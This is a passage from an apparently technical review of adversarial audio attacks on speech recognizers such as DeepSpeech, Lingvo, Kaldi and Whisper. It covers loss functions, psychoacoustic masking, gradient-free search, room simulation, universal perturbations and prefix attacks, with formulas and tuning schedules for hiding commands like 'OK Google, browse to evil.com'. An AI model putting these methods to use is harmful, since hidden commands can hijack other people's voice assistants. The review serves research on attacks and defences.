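$$\text{minimize}\ \ \sum_i\delta_i^2+\sum_i c_i\,\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)\le\tau.$$

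Every frame has its own weight $c_i$ because some characters are harder to force than others. With a single weight, the hardest character would set the weight for the whole sentence.

With the alignment n, o, o in the invented example, "o" already scores highest in frames 2 and 3, so their loss is zero. Frame 1 has a loss of $0.6-0.3=0.3$. The search can stop once "n" scores slightly higher than "g", for example 0.46 against 0.44.

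At that point the result depends on the decoder. Greedy decoding picks the most probable symbol in each frame and writes "no". Beam search adds up the probabilities of alignments that lead to the same text, so it would write "go". The total over all alignments is 0.377 for "go" and 0.348 for "no", because frame 2 still gives "g" a higher probability than "n".

DeepSpeech behaved in the same way. The improved loss reduced the average noise from −31 dB to −38 dB, which is less than half the amplitude, but it guaranteed success only against greedy decoding. With beam search, the transcript was often closer to the target than to the original but did not match it. DeepSpeech normally uses beam search with 500 candidates, so −31 dB is a better estimate of the noise level the attack needed in ordinary use.

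### Dense text, music and silence

DeepSpeech outputs one symbol per frame, so it can write at most 50 characters per second, while ordinary speech contains roughly 15. Carlini and Wagner could make it write at the maximum rate, although this took louder noise. At that rate every frame must hold a new character, so only one alignment is possible, and the improved loss works without a first run to find it. Such a target can't contain double letters, since the blank between them would use up a frame.

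They also started from five-second clips of classical music without any speech. Making DeepSpeech transcribe these clips as sentences took 20,000 steps instead of 5,000. Making it write nothing was the easiest task, and they counted any sequence of blanks and spaces as silence.

| Goal | Average noise level | Peak amplitude relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen sentence | −31 dB | 2.8% |
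| A chosen sentence, greedy decoding only | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 13% |
| A chosen sentence from music | −20 dB | 10% |
| Silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

Carlini and Wagner use the result on silence to explain why longer recordings are easier to alter. A long recording contains many sounds, so the attack can suppress the ones it doesn't need with little noise and build the target sentence from the rest. In a short recording, it has to create sounds that aren't there.

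### Recognizers with an encoder and a decoder

CTC treats the symbols in different frames as independent once the recording is given. Many later recognizers instead have two connected networks. An encoder turns the spectral features into a sequence of vectors. A decoder then writes the text piece by piece, and each new piece depends on the recording and on the pieces before it. There are no alignments to add up, so the loss is simply

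$$-\ln\Pr(t\mid x+\delta)=-\sum_j\ln p(t_j\mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1},\,x+\delta).$$

This is the cross-entropy loss, which is also used to train such recognizers. An attacker can replace the CTC loss with it and leave the rest of the method almost unchanged.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, did this with Lingvo, a Google recognizer that was among the best at the time. Their search starts with $\delta=0$ and repeats the update

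$$\delta\leftarrow\text{clip}_\epsilon\left(\delta-\eta\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_\delta\,\ell)\right).$$

Each step moves every sample by the same small amount $\eta$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Clipping keeps the total change to each sample within $\epsilon$, which starts large and shrinks during the search. A later stage makes the noise harder to hear.

Qin and colleagues paired each of 1,000 audiobook recordings with an unrelated target sentence of about the same length. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings perfectly, but with the noise added it wrote all 1,000 target sentences without error. Carlini and Wagner's original method also succeeded on all 100 recordings used for comparison.

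The attack needed more adjustment to work on Whisper, a recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) found that the standard attack had trouble because the first piece of the target sentence was particularly hard to force. One reason may be that the decoder gives the rest of the sentence a higher probability once the opening words are in place. For example, if it gives the first piece a probability of 0.2 and the next two 0.9 each, the first contributes 1.61 of the total loss of 1.82.

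Olivier and Raj therefore changed the loss to

$$\frac{1}{L+\lambda}\left[(1+\lambda)\,\ell_1+\sum_{j=2}^{L}\ell_j\right],$$

where $L$ is the number of pieces and $\ell_j$ is the loss of piece $j$. They set $\lambda=1$, so the first piece counts double. The noise limit starts at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 15 dB, and the program multiplies it by 0.7 after each success, up to eight times. That can reduce the permitted amplitude to 6% of its starting value. For a version of Whisper with 769 million parameters, the 2,000 steps took about 25 minutes on a data-center graphics card. With "OK Google, browse to evil.com" as the target, the attack succeeded on between 9 and 17 of 17 recordings, depending on the version of Whisper.

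### Attacks without gradients

Someone attacking a commercial service usually can't compute its gradients. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava showed that a genetic search works without them, at least for short commands. They attacked a small network that sorts one-second clips into words such as "yes", "no", "up" and "down". The attack needs score-based access and works much like the genetic search on film reviews, but it adds random noise to copies of the clip instead of swapping in synonyms. It scores each copy by the probability the model gives to the target word.

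The noise affects only the last 8 of the 16 bits in each sample, so it can change a sample by at most 255 units. Alzantot and colleagues took 500 clips and tried to get each one recognized as each of nine other words. They succeeded within 500 rounds in 87% of the 4,500 cases, with a median time of 37 seconds, and the untargeted version of the attack always worked.

In a listening test, 23 people labelled 1,500 of the successful clips. They gave the original word 89% of the time, the attacker's word 0.6% of the time, and some other answer otherwise. Alzantot and colleagues don't report how often people misheard the unaltered clips, so it isn't clear how many of the errors the noise caused.

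Making a recognizer choose the wrong word from a short list is far easier than making it write a chosen sentence. Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018) attacked DeepSpeech in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, using its output probabilities but not its gradients. Their targets were random pairs of common words. They also set DeepSpeech to greedy decoding, which made the task easier.

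Their attack begins with a genetic search that scores each copy by its CTC loss. To make the noise less noticeable, it adds only frequencies above 7,000 hertz, where hearing is less sensitive. The program also adjusts how often it adds noise. If $q$ is the probability of changing a sample and $s$ is the best score in a round, the rule is

$$q_{\text{new}}=\alpha\,q_{\text{old}}+\frac{\beta}{|s_{\text{new}}-s_{\text{old}}|}.$$

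When the scores stop improving, the denominator shrinks and the program adds more noise, which can get the search out of a dead end.

Random changes become inefficient when only a letter or two is still wrong. At a distance of two letters or fewer from the target, Taori and colleagues switch to estimating the gradient. They change one sample by a small amount $h$, query the recognizer again and divide the difference in loss by $h$:

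$$g_i\approx\frac{\ell(x+h\,e_i)-\ell(x)}{h},$$

where $e_i$ is 1 at sample $i$ and 0 everywhere else. A five-second clip has 80,000 samples, so a complete estimate would take 80,000 queries for one step. With white-box access, a single backward pass gives all these values. Taori and colleagues estimate only 100 randomly chosen ones per step.

After 3,000 rounds, the attack had produced the exact target for 35% of 100 recordings, and 22% had needed fewer than 1,000 rounds. Transcripts differed from the target by 2.3 letters on average. Taori and colleagues report a similarity of 89.25% between transcript and target, but they divide the number of wrong letters by the length of the original transcript, so the percentage understates an error of 2.3 letters in a target of two short words.

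The noise was also louder. The altered recordings had an average correlation of 94.6% with the originals, compared with 99.9% for Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. If the noise is unrelated to the speech, these figures correspond to signal-to-noise ratios of about 9 dB and 27 dB.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) compares several attacks on DeepSpeech. It reports that even with up to 200,000 queries per recording, neither a genetic attack nor one using estimated gradients reached 100% success, although both could see the recognizer's scores.

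Attackers who see only the transcript can start with audio that the recognizer already transcribes as the target sentence and move it toward the recording they want people to hear, much as label-only attacks on text do. In one test, the same paper's attack, Occam, quickly reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 12.86 dB, at which the noise has about 5% of the speech's energy. An older evolutionary method could need hundreds of thousands of queries to get from 1.20 dB to that ratio.

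The number of queries still limits what researchers test. *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) presents a search that uses only Whisper's final transcripts and counts any wrong transcript as a success. The search targets the smallest version of Whisper, partly because a faster recognizer lets it try more candidates in the same time.

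## When can listeners not hear the noise?

Carlini and Wagner kept their noise quiet by limiting its largest sample, but most people can still hear it. In a listening test by Qin and colleagues, 66% of listeners reported noise in clips altered by this method, compared with 19% for unaltered clips. Qin and colleagues then moved the noise to places where the speech covers it, and the share reporting noise fell to 23%.

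### Why the largest sample is a poor guide

Changing one sample of a five-second recording by 500 units makes a brief click at most, while changing all 80,000 samples that much makes a continuous noise with 80,000 times the energy, although the largest change is the same. *WaveGuard* (2021), a paper on defenses, calls noise limited to 500 units per sample "fairly perceptible".

A limit on each sample also does not make the noise quieter during pauses, when there is no speech to cover it. *TransferBreaker* (2026) adds noise with only about 1/500 of the speech's energy, but acknowledges that listeners may faintly hear it in the pauses.

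Whether listeners can hear a noise also depends on its frequency. The threshold in quiet is the lowest level at which a person can hear a sound when nothing else is playing. A standard formula gives a threshold of about 23 dB for a tone of 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz, where hearing is most sensitive. These decibels measure the strength of a sound in the air relative to a fixed reference, not relative to the speech.

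Other sounds raise the threshold. The ear processes sound in frequency bands, so a loud tone drowns out quieter sounds in its own band and in neighbouring ones. This effect is called masking, and the loud sound is the masker. MP3 compression uses masking to save space by discarding detail that listeners would not hear.

### Computing the masking threshold

The masking threshold is the level, frequency by frequency, below which louder sounds nearby hide a sound. Qin and colleagues compute it from the original recording in five steps:

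1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds), and use a Fourier transform to measure the energy at each frequency.
2. Convert the energies to decibels and shift the scale so that the strongest component is at 96 dB. An audio file doesn't determine how loudly someone will play it, so the program has to assume a volume.
3. Choose the maskers. A masker must be a peak in the spectrum, exceed the threshold in quiet, and be the strongest component within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the main range of hearing into 24 bands like those of the ear.
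4. Compute how far the effect of each masker spreads to other frequencies.
5. Add up the effects of all the maskers and the threshold in quiet.

A frequency of $f$ hertz has the Bark value

$$b(f)=13\arctan\left(\frac{0.76f}{1000}\right)+3.5\arctan\left(\left(\frac{f}{7500}\right)^2\right).$$

Take a masker with level $L$ at Bark value $b_m$, and another frequency that lies $\Delta$ Bark above it (or below it, if $\Delta$ is negative). The masker hides sounds at that frequency up to the level

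$$T=L-6.025-0.275\,b_m+\begin{cases}27\,\Delta & \text{if }\Delta\le 0,\\ \left(-27+0.37\max(L-40,\,0)\right)\Delta & \text{if }\Delta>0.\end{cases}$$

The effect falls by 27 dB per Bark toward lower frequencies. Toward higher frequencies it falls more slowly, especially for loud maskers. If $Q(f)$ is the threshold in quiet and $T_m(f)$ is the effect of masker $m$, the complete masking threshold is

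$$\theta(f)=10\log_{10}\left(10^{Q(f)/10}+\sum_m 10^{T_m(f)/10}\right).$$

The formula adds energies, so two maskers that would each hide sounds up to 40 dB together hide them up to 43 dB.

In a hypothetical example, the only masker is a 1,000 Hz tone at 70 dB, and there are two noise components at 30 dB, each with 1% of the tone's amplitude.

| Noise component | Level | Hidden by the tone up to | Threshold in quiet | Masking threshold | Result |
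|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 Hz | 30 dB | 42.7 dB | 2.7 dB | 42.7 dB | hidden |
| 3,000 Hz | 30 dB | −51 dB | −4.6 dB | −4.6 dB | heard |

The two components are equally strong, so neither a limit on the largest sample nor the signal-to-noise ratio can distinguish them. The component at 1,200 Hz could be 12 dB louder and still be inaudible. At 800 Hz, which is as far below the tone as 1,200 Hz is above it, the threshold is 24.7 dB, so a listener would hear the noise.

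The threshold is still an approximation. Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a pure tone, which is cautious because noise-like sounds mask more strongly. Their assumption about playback volume is less safe. Turning up the volume makes both the speech and the noise louder but does not change the threshold in quiet, so a listener may start to hear noise that no masker covers.

### The two-stage attack

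Qin and colleagues penalize only the part of the noise that rises above the masking threshold. If $p_\delta(k)$ is the level of the noise in frequency bin $k$, on the same scale as the threshold, the penalty for a window with $K$ bins is

$$\ell_\theta=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\max\left(p_\delta(k)-\theta(k),\ 0\right).$$

In the invented example, the component at 1,200 Hz adds nothing to this sum, while the one at 3,000 Hz adds 34.6 dB. The attack then minimizes

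$$\ell=\ell_{\text{recognizer}}+\alpha\,\ell_\theta,$$

where the first term is the loss for the target sentence and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty.

Minimizing this expression from the start worked badly, because it is hard to push loud noise under the threshold while also fooling the recognizer. Qin and colleagues therefore split the search in two:

1. For 1,000 steps, ignore the masking threshold and run the usual search under a shrinking size limit. The limit starts at 2,000 units per sample. The program checks the transcript every 10 steps and tightens the limit by at least 20% whenever the attack works.
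2. For another 4,000 steps, drop the size limit and minimize the combined expression, starting from the noise already found. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0.05. Every 20 steps, the program multiplies it by 1.2 if the transcript matches the target. Every 50 steps, it multiplies it by 0.8 if the transcript doesn't match.

The penalty's weight rises as long as the recognizer still outputs the target, so the search keeps moving noise to where listeners can't hear it until the attack is about to fail. Ten successful checks in a row make the weight about six times as large. Some of the final noise may still exceed the threshold, because the penalty discourages this but doesn't prevent it.

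Lingvo still output all 1,000 target sentences, so hiding the noise did not make any of the attacks fail. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) applies almost the same penalty formula to noise meant to stop speech-synthesis systems from copying a voice.

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online to listen to 100 of the clips through headphones, and excluded three who failed simple control questions. Each person completed 20 tasks in one of three experiments and could replay the clips.

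In the first experiment, people heard one clip and said whether it contained any background noise. They reported noise in 23% of clips with the masked attack and 19% of clean clips, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second, they heard two versions of a clip and chose the more natural one. They preferred the original to Carlini and Wagner's version 82% of the time, and to the masked version 66% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. If listeners chose correctly whenever they heard the noise and guessed otherwise, they heard the masked noise in about a third of the pairs.

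In the third experiment, listeners judged whether two clips were identical. They answered yes for 76% of the pairs with masked noise, 24% of the pairs with Carlini and Wagner's noise, and 85% of the pairs that actually were identical.

### Hiding commands from listeners on Kaldi

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, had already used masking against Kaldi, a widely used open-source toolkit. Kaldi's neural network estimates which speech sounds are present, and a separate search then finds the most likely words. The researchers also partly reverse-engineered an Amazon Echo's software and found signs that it used Kaldi.

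Their attack takes its hearing thresholds from MP3 compression. For each moment and frequency, it computes how much room is left for noise:

$$\text{room}=H-D+\lambda.$$

Here $H$ is the hearing threshold, $D$ is the current noise level, and $\lambda$ is the number of decibels by which the noise may exceed the threshold. The attack scales its gradient by how much louder the noise can get before it reaches that limit. Where the noise has already reached the limit, the scaled gradient is zero and the attack stops changing the sound there.

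The tolerance strongly affects whether the attack succeeds. The table gives the word error rate between Kaldi's transcript and the attacker's target after 1,000 steps on speech recordings, so a low rate means the attack worked.

| Tolerance $\lambda$ | Word error rate against the target |
|---|---|
| no hearing thresholds | 1.8% |
| 40 dB | 5.0% |
| 30 dB | 7.5% |
| 10 dB | 77.0% |
| 0 dB | 128.9% |

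Rates can exceed 100% because Kaldi may write extra words. These averages understate how well the strict settings work for an attacker who can keep trying. With up to 5,000 steps and random pairs of recordings and targets, 91 to 98 of 100 attempts produced the exact target in every setting, including a tolerance of zero.

Schönherr and colleagues also used Kaldi's alignment program to place each sound of the target where it best fits the original recording. With a tolerance of 20 dB and 500 steps, this lowered the error rate from 64% to 36% and reduced the audible noise.

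Even with a tolerance of zero, some noise exceeded the thresholds, because changing one frequency also affects its neighbours. After 500 steps on speech, the measure of noise above the thresholds was 3.05 dB, compared with 10.11 dB when the attack ignored them.

In a soundproof room, 22 people transcribed original and altered clips. They got 12.59% of the words wrong in the originals and 12.61% in the altered clips, and nobody understood the hidden sentence. The attack easily meets the lenient standard that a listener still hears the original words.

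Another 30 people rated sound quality from 0 to 100 in a MUSHRA test, a standard method in audio engineering. They heard the original as a reference, then rated several versions, including an unlabeled copy of the original. After excluding three people, Schönherr and colleagues found that masked clips scored significantly higher than unmasked ones but usually lower than the original. The masked versions came close to the original in only one of the nine sets of clips, a recording of twittering birds. Schönherr and colleagues recommend birdsong or music to an attacker who can choose the recording, because there is no speech for the attack to suppress.

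### Merging the two stages

*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) includes the masking penalty from the first step. Its masking model distinguishes tones from noise-like sounds. The penalty's weight starts low enough for the attack to succeed on any recording. It rises by 10% after a run of successful steps and falls after 100 failures in a row, so a single chance success or failure affects it less.

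The experiments used a recognizer built with the SpeechBrain toolkit, 50 recordings and four target sentences. The masked attack made the recognizer output the target sentence in 95.5% of cases, compared with 94.5% for an unmasked version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The masked noise had roughly 37 times as much energy relative to the speech, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 7.06 dB, compared with 22.74 dB for the unmasked attack.

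In a survey, 25 colleagues and friends still preferred the masked version. They called it clean 36% of the time, compared with 14% for the unmasked version. When they ranked four attacks by sound quality, the masked one averaged 1.18 and the unmasked one 2.58. The percentages are rough because each person judged only two clips of each kind for most questions, but the difference in rank is large.

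These results are much worse than those of Qin and colleagues, whose listeners called 77% of the masked clips clean. Noise with a fifth of the speech's energy is hard to hide even with a good masking model. The recognizers, target sentences and listeners also differed, and Ettenhofer and colleagues did not run the two-stage attack for comparison, so their experiment doesn't show whether merging the stages helped.

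### Scores in place of listeners

Listening tests are slow, so many papers use a program that predicts how people would rate the sound. The best known is PESQ, which compares the altered recording with the original and gives a score of up to 4.5. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Szurley and Kolter, 2019) used it to evaluate attacks on DeepSpeech with the target "open the door". The attack penalizes noise less at frequencies where the masking threshold is high. Adding this rule lowered the average signal-to-noise ratio from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, more than doubling the noise energy, but raised the PESQ score from 3.3 to 4.0.

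Szurley and Kolter present PESQ as a replacement for human listeners. It rates masked noise as sounding better than weaker unmasked noise, which matches the listening tests. But a high score doesn't prove that people hear no difference, and Szurley and Kolter didn't check their scores with listeners. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) compared existing measures with the judgments of 200 volunteers on altered music, and concluded that the field needs a measure closer to human hearing.

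Some newer quality scores use neural networks to rate a clip without access to the original. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tunes its comparison attacks to cause as many errors as possible while keeping three such scores above 2.5. That threshold falls between "poor" and "fair" on the usual 1-to-5 scale, so it limits how bad the clip can sound but doesn't test whether listeners can hear the noise.

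A neural network that scores audio can also be fooled by adversarial examples. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) attacked programs that remove background noise from speech. When they tried using neural quality scores as the attack's goal, the search found sounds that fooled the scoring network instead of making the speech unintelligible.

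### What should "imperceptible" mean?

Qin et al. and Ettenhofer et al. asked listeners nearly the same three questions. The table compares the answers. "Unmasked" means Carlini and Wagner's method or an adaptation of it.

| Question | Study | Clean original | Masked attack | Unmasked attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clip: is it clean? (share "yes") | Qin | 81% | 77% | 34% |
| | Ettenhofer | 82% | 36% | 14% |
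| Two clips: are they identical? (share "yes") | Qin | 85% | 76% | 24% |
| | Ettenhofer | 90% | 44% | 0% |
| Two clips: which is the original? (share correct) | Qin | – | 66% | 82% |
| | Ettenhofer | – | 80% | 80% |

The single-clip question is closest to a real attack, because the victim of a hidden command normally has no clean copy to compare it with. It is also the easiest test for an attack to pass, because a listener may attribute a slight hiss to the microphone, and a fifth of the answers about clean recordings already report noise.

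Listeners' answers also depend on the other clips they hear. When Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a louder attack, the share of listeners who reported noise in the clean audio fell from 19% to 6%. The researchers suspect that obviously noisy clips made the clean ones easier to recognize. A fair test therefore has to compare altered and clean clips within the same session.

Asking listeners which clip is the original is a stricter test than asking whether two clips are identical. Listeners know that one clip is altered and have to choose, so even a vague impression helps them. When asked whether the clips are identical, they can ignore that impression and answer "yes". This may be why the masked attack of Qin and colleagues came within nine points of clean audio when listeners judged whether clips were identical, but listeners could still pick out the original more often than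 chance. The attack is therefore hard to notice, but not imperceptible in the strict sense that nobody can tell the recordings apart.

Stricter thresholds can bring an attack closer to that standard, at least for an easier goal. Because listeners had heard the noise in earlier masked attacks, Schwarzer and colleagues lowered all the masking thresholds by 12 dB, which cuts the permitted amplitude to a quarter. They also required the noise to stay below the thresholds instead of penalizing it for exceeding them. Their model includes sounds just before or after a louder one, since the louder sound can mask those as well.

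Fifteen audio professionals then heard a clean clip and its altered version, and were asked which one matched a third clip. They were right 59% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing, though accuracy varied by listener and clip. With only 12 pairs per person, the test could easily miss a small audible difference. The attack also had an easier goal, which was only to make the denoiser's output unintelligible. When Schwarzer and colleagues tried to make it output a chosen sentence, listeners could barely hear that sentence.

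### Does a 20 dB limit keep noise inaudible?

Many papers require a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 20 dB, which means the noise has no more than 1% of the speech's energy. *SirenAttack* (2019) attributes this threshold for imperceptible noise to the recording industry's international federation, then argues that its own clips are acceptable below it. *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2019) repeats the figure from another paper on attacks. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) used a 20 dB limit for noise that disrupts live transcription. They note that limits on individual samples predict audibility poorly, and they chose the signal-to-noise ratio because the ear responds to energy, but they ran no listening test.

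Ettenhofer and colleagues' unmasked attack averaged 22.74 dB, quieter than the rule requires, but it failed all three tests. Listeners called it clean 14% of the time, never judged it identical to the original, and picked out the original in 80% of pairs. Schönherr and colleagues' masked attacks averaged 17.9 to 21.8 dB, and listeners usually rated such clips below the original. The noise in *TransferBreaker* is five times weaker than a 20 dB limit allows, yet its PESQ score is only 3.0.

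Carefully masked noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB might still pass the single-clip test, but the ratio can't guarantee it because it doesn't account for the noise's frequency. In the invented example with the 1,000 Hz tone, the component at 3,000 Hz is audible even though its signal-to-noise ratio is 40 dB.

A 20 dB limit does keep the words intelligible. Listeners in the survey by Ettenhofer and colleagues transcribed every clip correctly, even when a version of the attack designed for playback in a room had an average ratio of only 3.6 dB. Intelligible speech may be enough for someone who adds noise to their own speech for privacy and doesn't mind a hiss, but someone hiding a command in a recording needs evidence from listeners that they can't hear the noise.

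## Does the noise still work in a room, on unknown speech or on another model?

The targeted attacks on DeepSpeech and Lingvo assume that the attacker can feed a file directly into the recognizer, already has the recording to be altered, and has a copy of the model. Someone attacking a voice assistant in a stranger's home may have none of these advantages.

The usual remedy is to average over whatever the attacker doesn't know. If $D$ is a random distortion of the sound and $t$ is the target text, the attacker solves

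$$\min_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_D\left[\ell\big(D(x+\delta),\,t\big)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over distortions. Each step of the search draws a new distortion and computes the gradient for that one, so over thousands of steps the search favors noise that works under most of them. This method is called expectation over transformation and comes from work on images. An attacker can also average over recordings to find noise that works on unknown speech, or over several recognizers to find noise that works on an unknown model.

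### Noise and compression

Faint random noise broke Carlini and Wagner's basic attack even without playback in a room. Averaging over random noise at −30 dB when computing the perturbation fixed this, but made the perturbation about 10 dB louder, or roughly three times the amplitude.

To survive MP3 compression, Carlini and Wagner's perturbation had to be about 15 dB louder, or 5.6 times the amplitude. Starting from their average of −31 dB, the earlier increase would bring the perturbation to about 9% of the speech's peak amplitude, and this one would bring it to about 16%. Compression has no useful gradient, so they compressed the audio, computed the loss, and then calculated the gradient as if compression had left the sound unchanged. Individual steps can be wrong, but the errors tend to average out.

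### What a room does to the sound

In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the altered recording and the victim's microphone picks it up. Carlini and Wagner's examples failed this test.

One reason is echo. A room impulse response is what a microphone records when someone makes a single sharp click in the room: the click itself, followed by its echoes. If $r_k$ is the strength of the echo that arrives $k$ samples late, the microphone records

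$$y_n=\sum_k r_k\,x_{n-k}.$$

Noise that depends on a precise balance between neighboring frequencies won't work in a room where echoes strengthen some of them and weaken others. In a hypothetical room, for example, a single echo arrives 10 milliseconds after the direct sound and is half as strong. A 1,000 Hz tone completes exactly 10 cycles in that time, so the echo adds to it and raises its amplitude to 1.5 times that of the direct sound. A 1,050 Hz tone completes 10.5 cycles, so the echo partly cancels it and lowers its amplitude to 0.5 times. If the microphone moves so that the echo travels 17 centimetres farther, the echo weakens the 1,000 Hz tone and strengthens the 1,050 Hz tone instead.

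Qin and colleagues tried to make their attack on Lingvo robust to echoes by simulating rooms of different sizes, with the loudspeaker and microphone in different positions. They used 1,000 random rooms to search for the noise and 100 others to test it. They first found noise that worked in one random room. They then raised the limit on the noise by 300 units per sample and required it to work in several random rooms at once. In a final stage, they added the masking penalty.

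| Attack | Exact target in simulated test rooms | Listeners reporting noise | Same listeners, clean clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, no room simulation | 0% | 23% | 19% |
| Room simulation, no masking | 63% | 100% | 6% |
| Both | 50% | 83% | 6% |

The echoes also raised Lingvo's word error rate on clean recordings from 4.5% to 15.4%. The final stage succeeded for only 81% of the recordings, and the 50% success rate appears to cover only those. If so, the rate over all recordings was about 40%. Qin and colleagues never played the clips through a loudspeaker.

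### Playing it through a loudspeaker

In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) played their sounds aloud. Their search averaged over 615 impulse responses from existing databases and added random background noise. It also limited the perturbation to 1,000–4,000 Hz, a range that ordinary loudspeakers and microphones reproduce.

The phrases "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google" were each hidden in two four-second clips of music, one by Bach and one by the pop act Owl City. DeepSpeech transcribed the exact phrase in all ten playbacks of each phrase and clip, both from a loudspeaker half a metre away and over FM radio. But the signal-to-noise ratios were low, from 13.4 dB down to 0.2 dB, where the noise has about 95% of the music's energy.

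The 100% success rate is also a result of selection. For each combination, Yakura and Sakuma played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and reported the quietest version that always worked. An attacker who can't test versions in the victim's room should expect a lower rate. No participant in their listening test heard the hidden phrase, but people can notice the noise without hearing the phrase.

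Ettenhofer and colleagues found that an attack can succeed in simulation and still fail in a real room. Their program generated new echoes for every step of the search. For the target "Please open the door", the attack without masking produced the exact sentence in 86% of simulated tests, but never when they played the same sounds in a small office with the microphone 50 centimetres from the loudspeaker.

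Matching the simulation to the room helped somewhat. Ettenhofer and colleagues didn't know the office's reverberation time, which is how long echoes take to die away, so they tried several ranges. With times between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds, 8.4% of playbacks produced the exact target. Two of the 50 recordings worked every time, accounting for almost half of the successes. The researchers suspect the simulation also needed to include distortion from the loudspeaker and microphone.

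The search also succeeded more often when the simulated echoes were more varied. Its success rate in simulation was 18% with a fixed pool of 32 impulse responses from different rooms, 46% with a pool of 128, and 86% with new echoes at every step. With a small pool, the search evidently finds noise that suits those particular echoes.

In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) simulated the equipment with a filter that removes very low and very high frequencies. The search averaged over more than 700 simulated rooms. It also shifted the recording by random amounts, because an attacker can't control where the recognizer's short windows begin. Protopopov then left out one element at a time and played each resulting recording ten times.

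| Included in the search, along with masking | Exact target in ten playbacks |
|---|---|
| Equipment filter, rooms and time shifts | 4 |
| Rooms and time shifts | 2 |
| Equipment filter and rooms | 1 |
| Equipment filter and time shifts | 0 |

With a single recording per row, the difference between four and two successes means little. Without the masking penalty, every version failed in all ten playbacks. Protopopov had expected masking to weaken the attack and instead concluded that it made the attack more robust. But the program increases the penalty only after the noise works in every simulated room, so the search for masked versions ran much longer, which may explain the improvement. The best masked version took 11.5 hours, while its unmasked counterpart took one hour. People could still hear the attack as noise in the recording.

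### One perturbation for any speech

Noise computed for a particular recording is useless against a live speaker, because the attacker doesn't have the recording until the person has finished talking. With a universal perturbation, the attacker instead computes one sound in advance and adds it to whatever the victim says.

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for such a sound against DeepSpeech. They count a recording as fooled if

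$$\frac{\text{edit distance}\big(C(x),\,C(x+v)\big)}{\text{length of }C(x)}>0.5,$$

where $v$ is the universal perturbation, $C$ gives the transcript, and the edit distance counts inserted, deleted and replaced characters. A few misspellings therefore don't count. The search goes through 5,000 recordings again and again:

1. Add the current $v$ to a recording and transcribe it.
2. If less than half of the transcript has changed, use the gradient to find a small extra change that pushes the recording past the threshold.
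3. Add that change to $v$, cut back any sample that exceeds the limit, and go on to the next recording.

The resulting sound lasts about nine seconds, and the attacker trims it or adds silence to match the length of the speech. At an average of −32 dB, it fooled DeepSpeech on 89% of recordings not used in the search, and at −42 dB, on 56%. Random noise with the same peak level did much worse, so the recordings must share some directions in which DeepSpeech is easy to disturb.

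Neekhara and colleagues call their noise "quasi-imperceptible" but ran no listening test. The noise is about as loud as Carlini and Wagner's and does not use masking, so people can probably hear it.

This attack is untargeted. Carlini and Wagner had asked whether a harder attack was possible, in which one perturbation turns any recording into a chosen phrase. *DUAP* (2026), which presents a universal attack on both speech and speaker recognition, credits Zong and colleagues with a method for forcing specific transcripts.

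### A short sound before the speech

An attacker may only need to add a sound before the speech, not over it. *Muting Whisper* (2024) describes a 0.64-second sound that, placed before any recording, makes Whisper return an empty transcript more than 97% of the time. The sound makes Whisper immediately produce the special marker that ends a transcript, so it doesn't transcribe the speech that follows.

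The same sound works across different speech datasets, but it depends on Whisper's end marker. The attack leaves the speech unchanged, but the added sound comes before the speech, so nothing masks it. In a later comparison, *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) classifies this attack as not stealthy.

Liu and colleagues extended the idea to other recognizers and other goals. They compute a prefix $p$ by solving

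$$\min_p\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\ell\big(p\oplus x,\ y(x)\big)\right],$$

where $p\oplus x$ is the prefix followed by speech $x$, and $y(x)$ is the transcript the attacker wants. They tried three goals on 13 open-source models:

- To insert a phrase, $y(x)$ is the phrase followed by the model's normal transcript of the speech. This worked 97.6% of the time on average, and the rest of the transcript had a word error rate of 8.2%.
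- To replace the whole transcript, $y(x)$ is a fixed sentence followed by the end of the transcript. This worked 93.4% of the time on the eight models that write text piece by piece.
- To make the transcript useless, the search drops the target text and instead pushes the model's internal representation of the sound as far as possible from its normal value. The average word error rate was 118%.

Liu and colleagues didn't try to replace whole transcripts on models that use CTC. In those models, a sound mainly affects the output for nearby frames, so a prefix can add words at the beginning but has no obvious way to erase speech several seconds later. In a model that writes the transcript piece by piece, controlling the first few words can affect the entire transcript.

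The prefix can't be too short. For one small version of Whisper, a one-second prefix inserted the phrase 98.7% of the time, a half-second one 45%, and a quarter-second one almost never.

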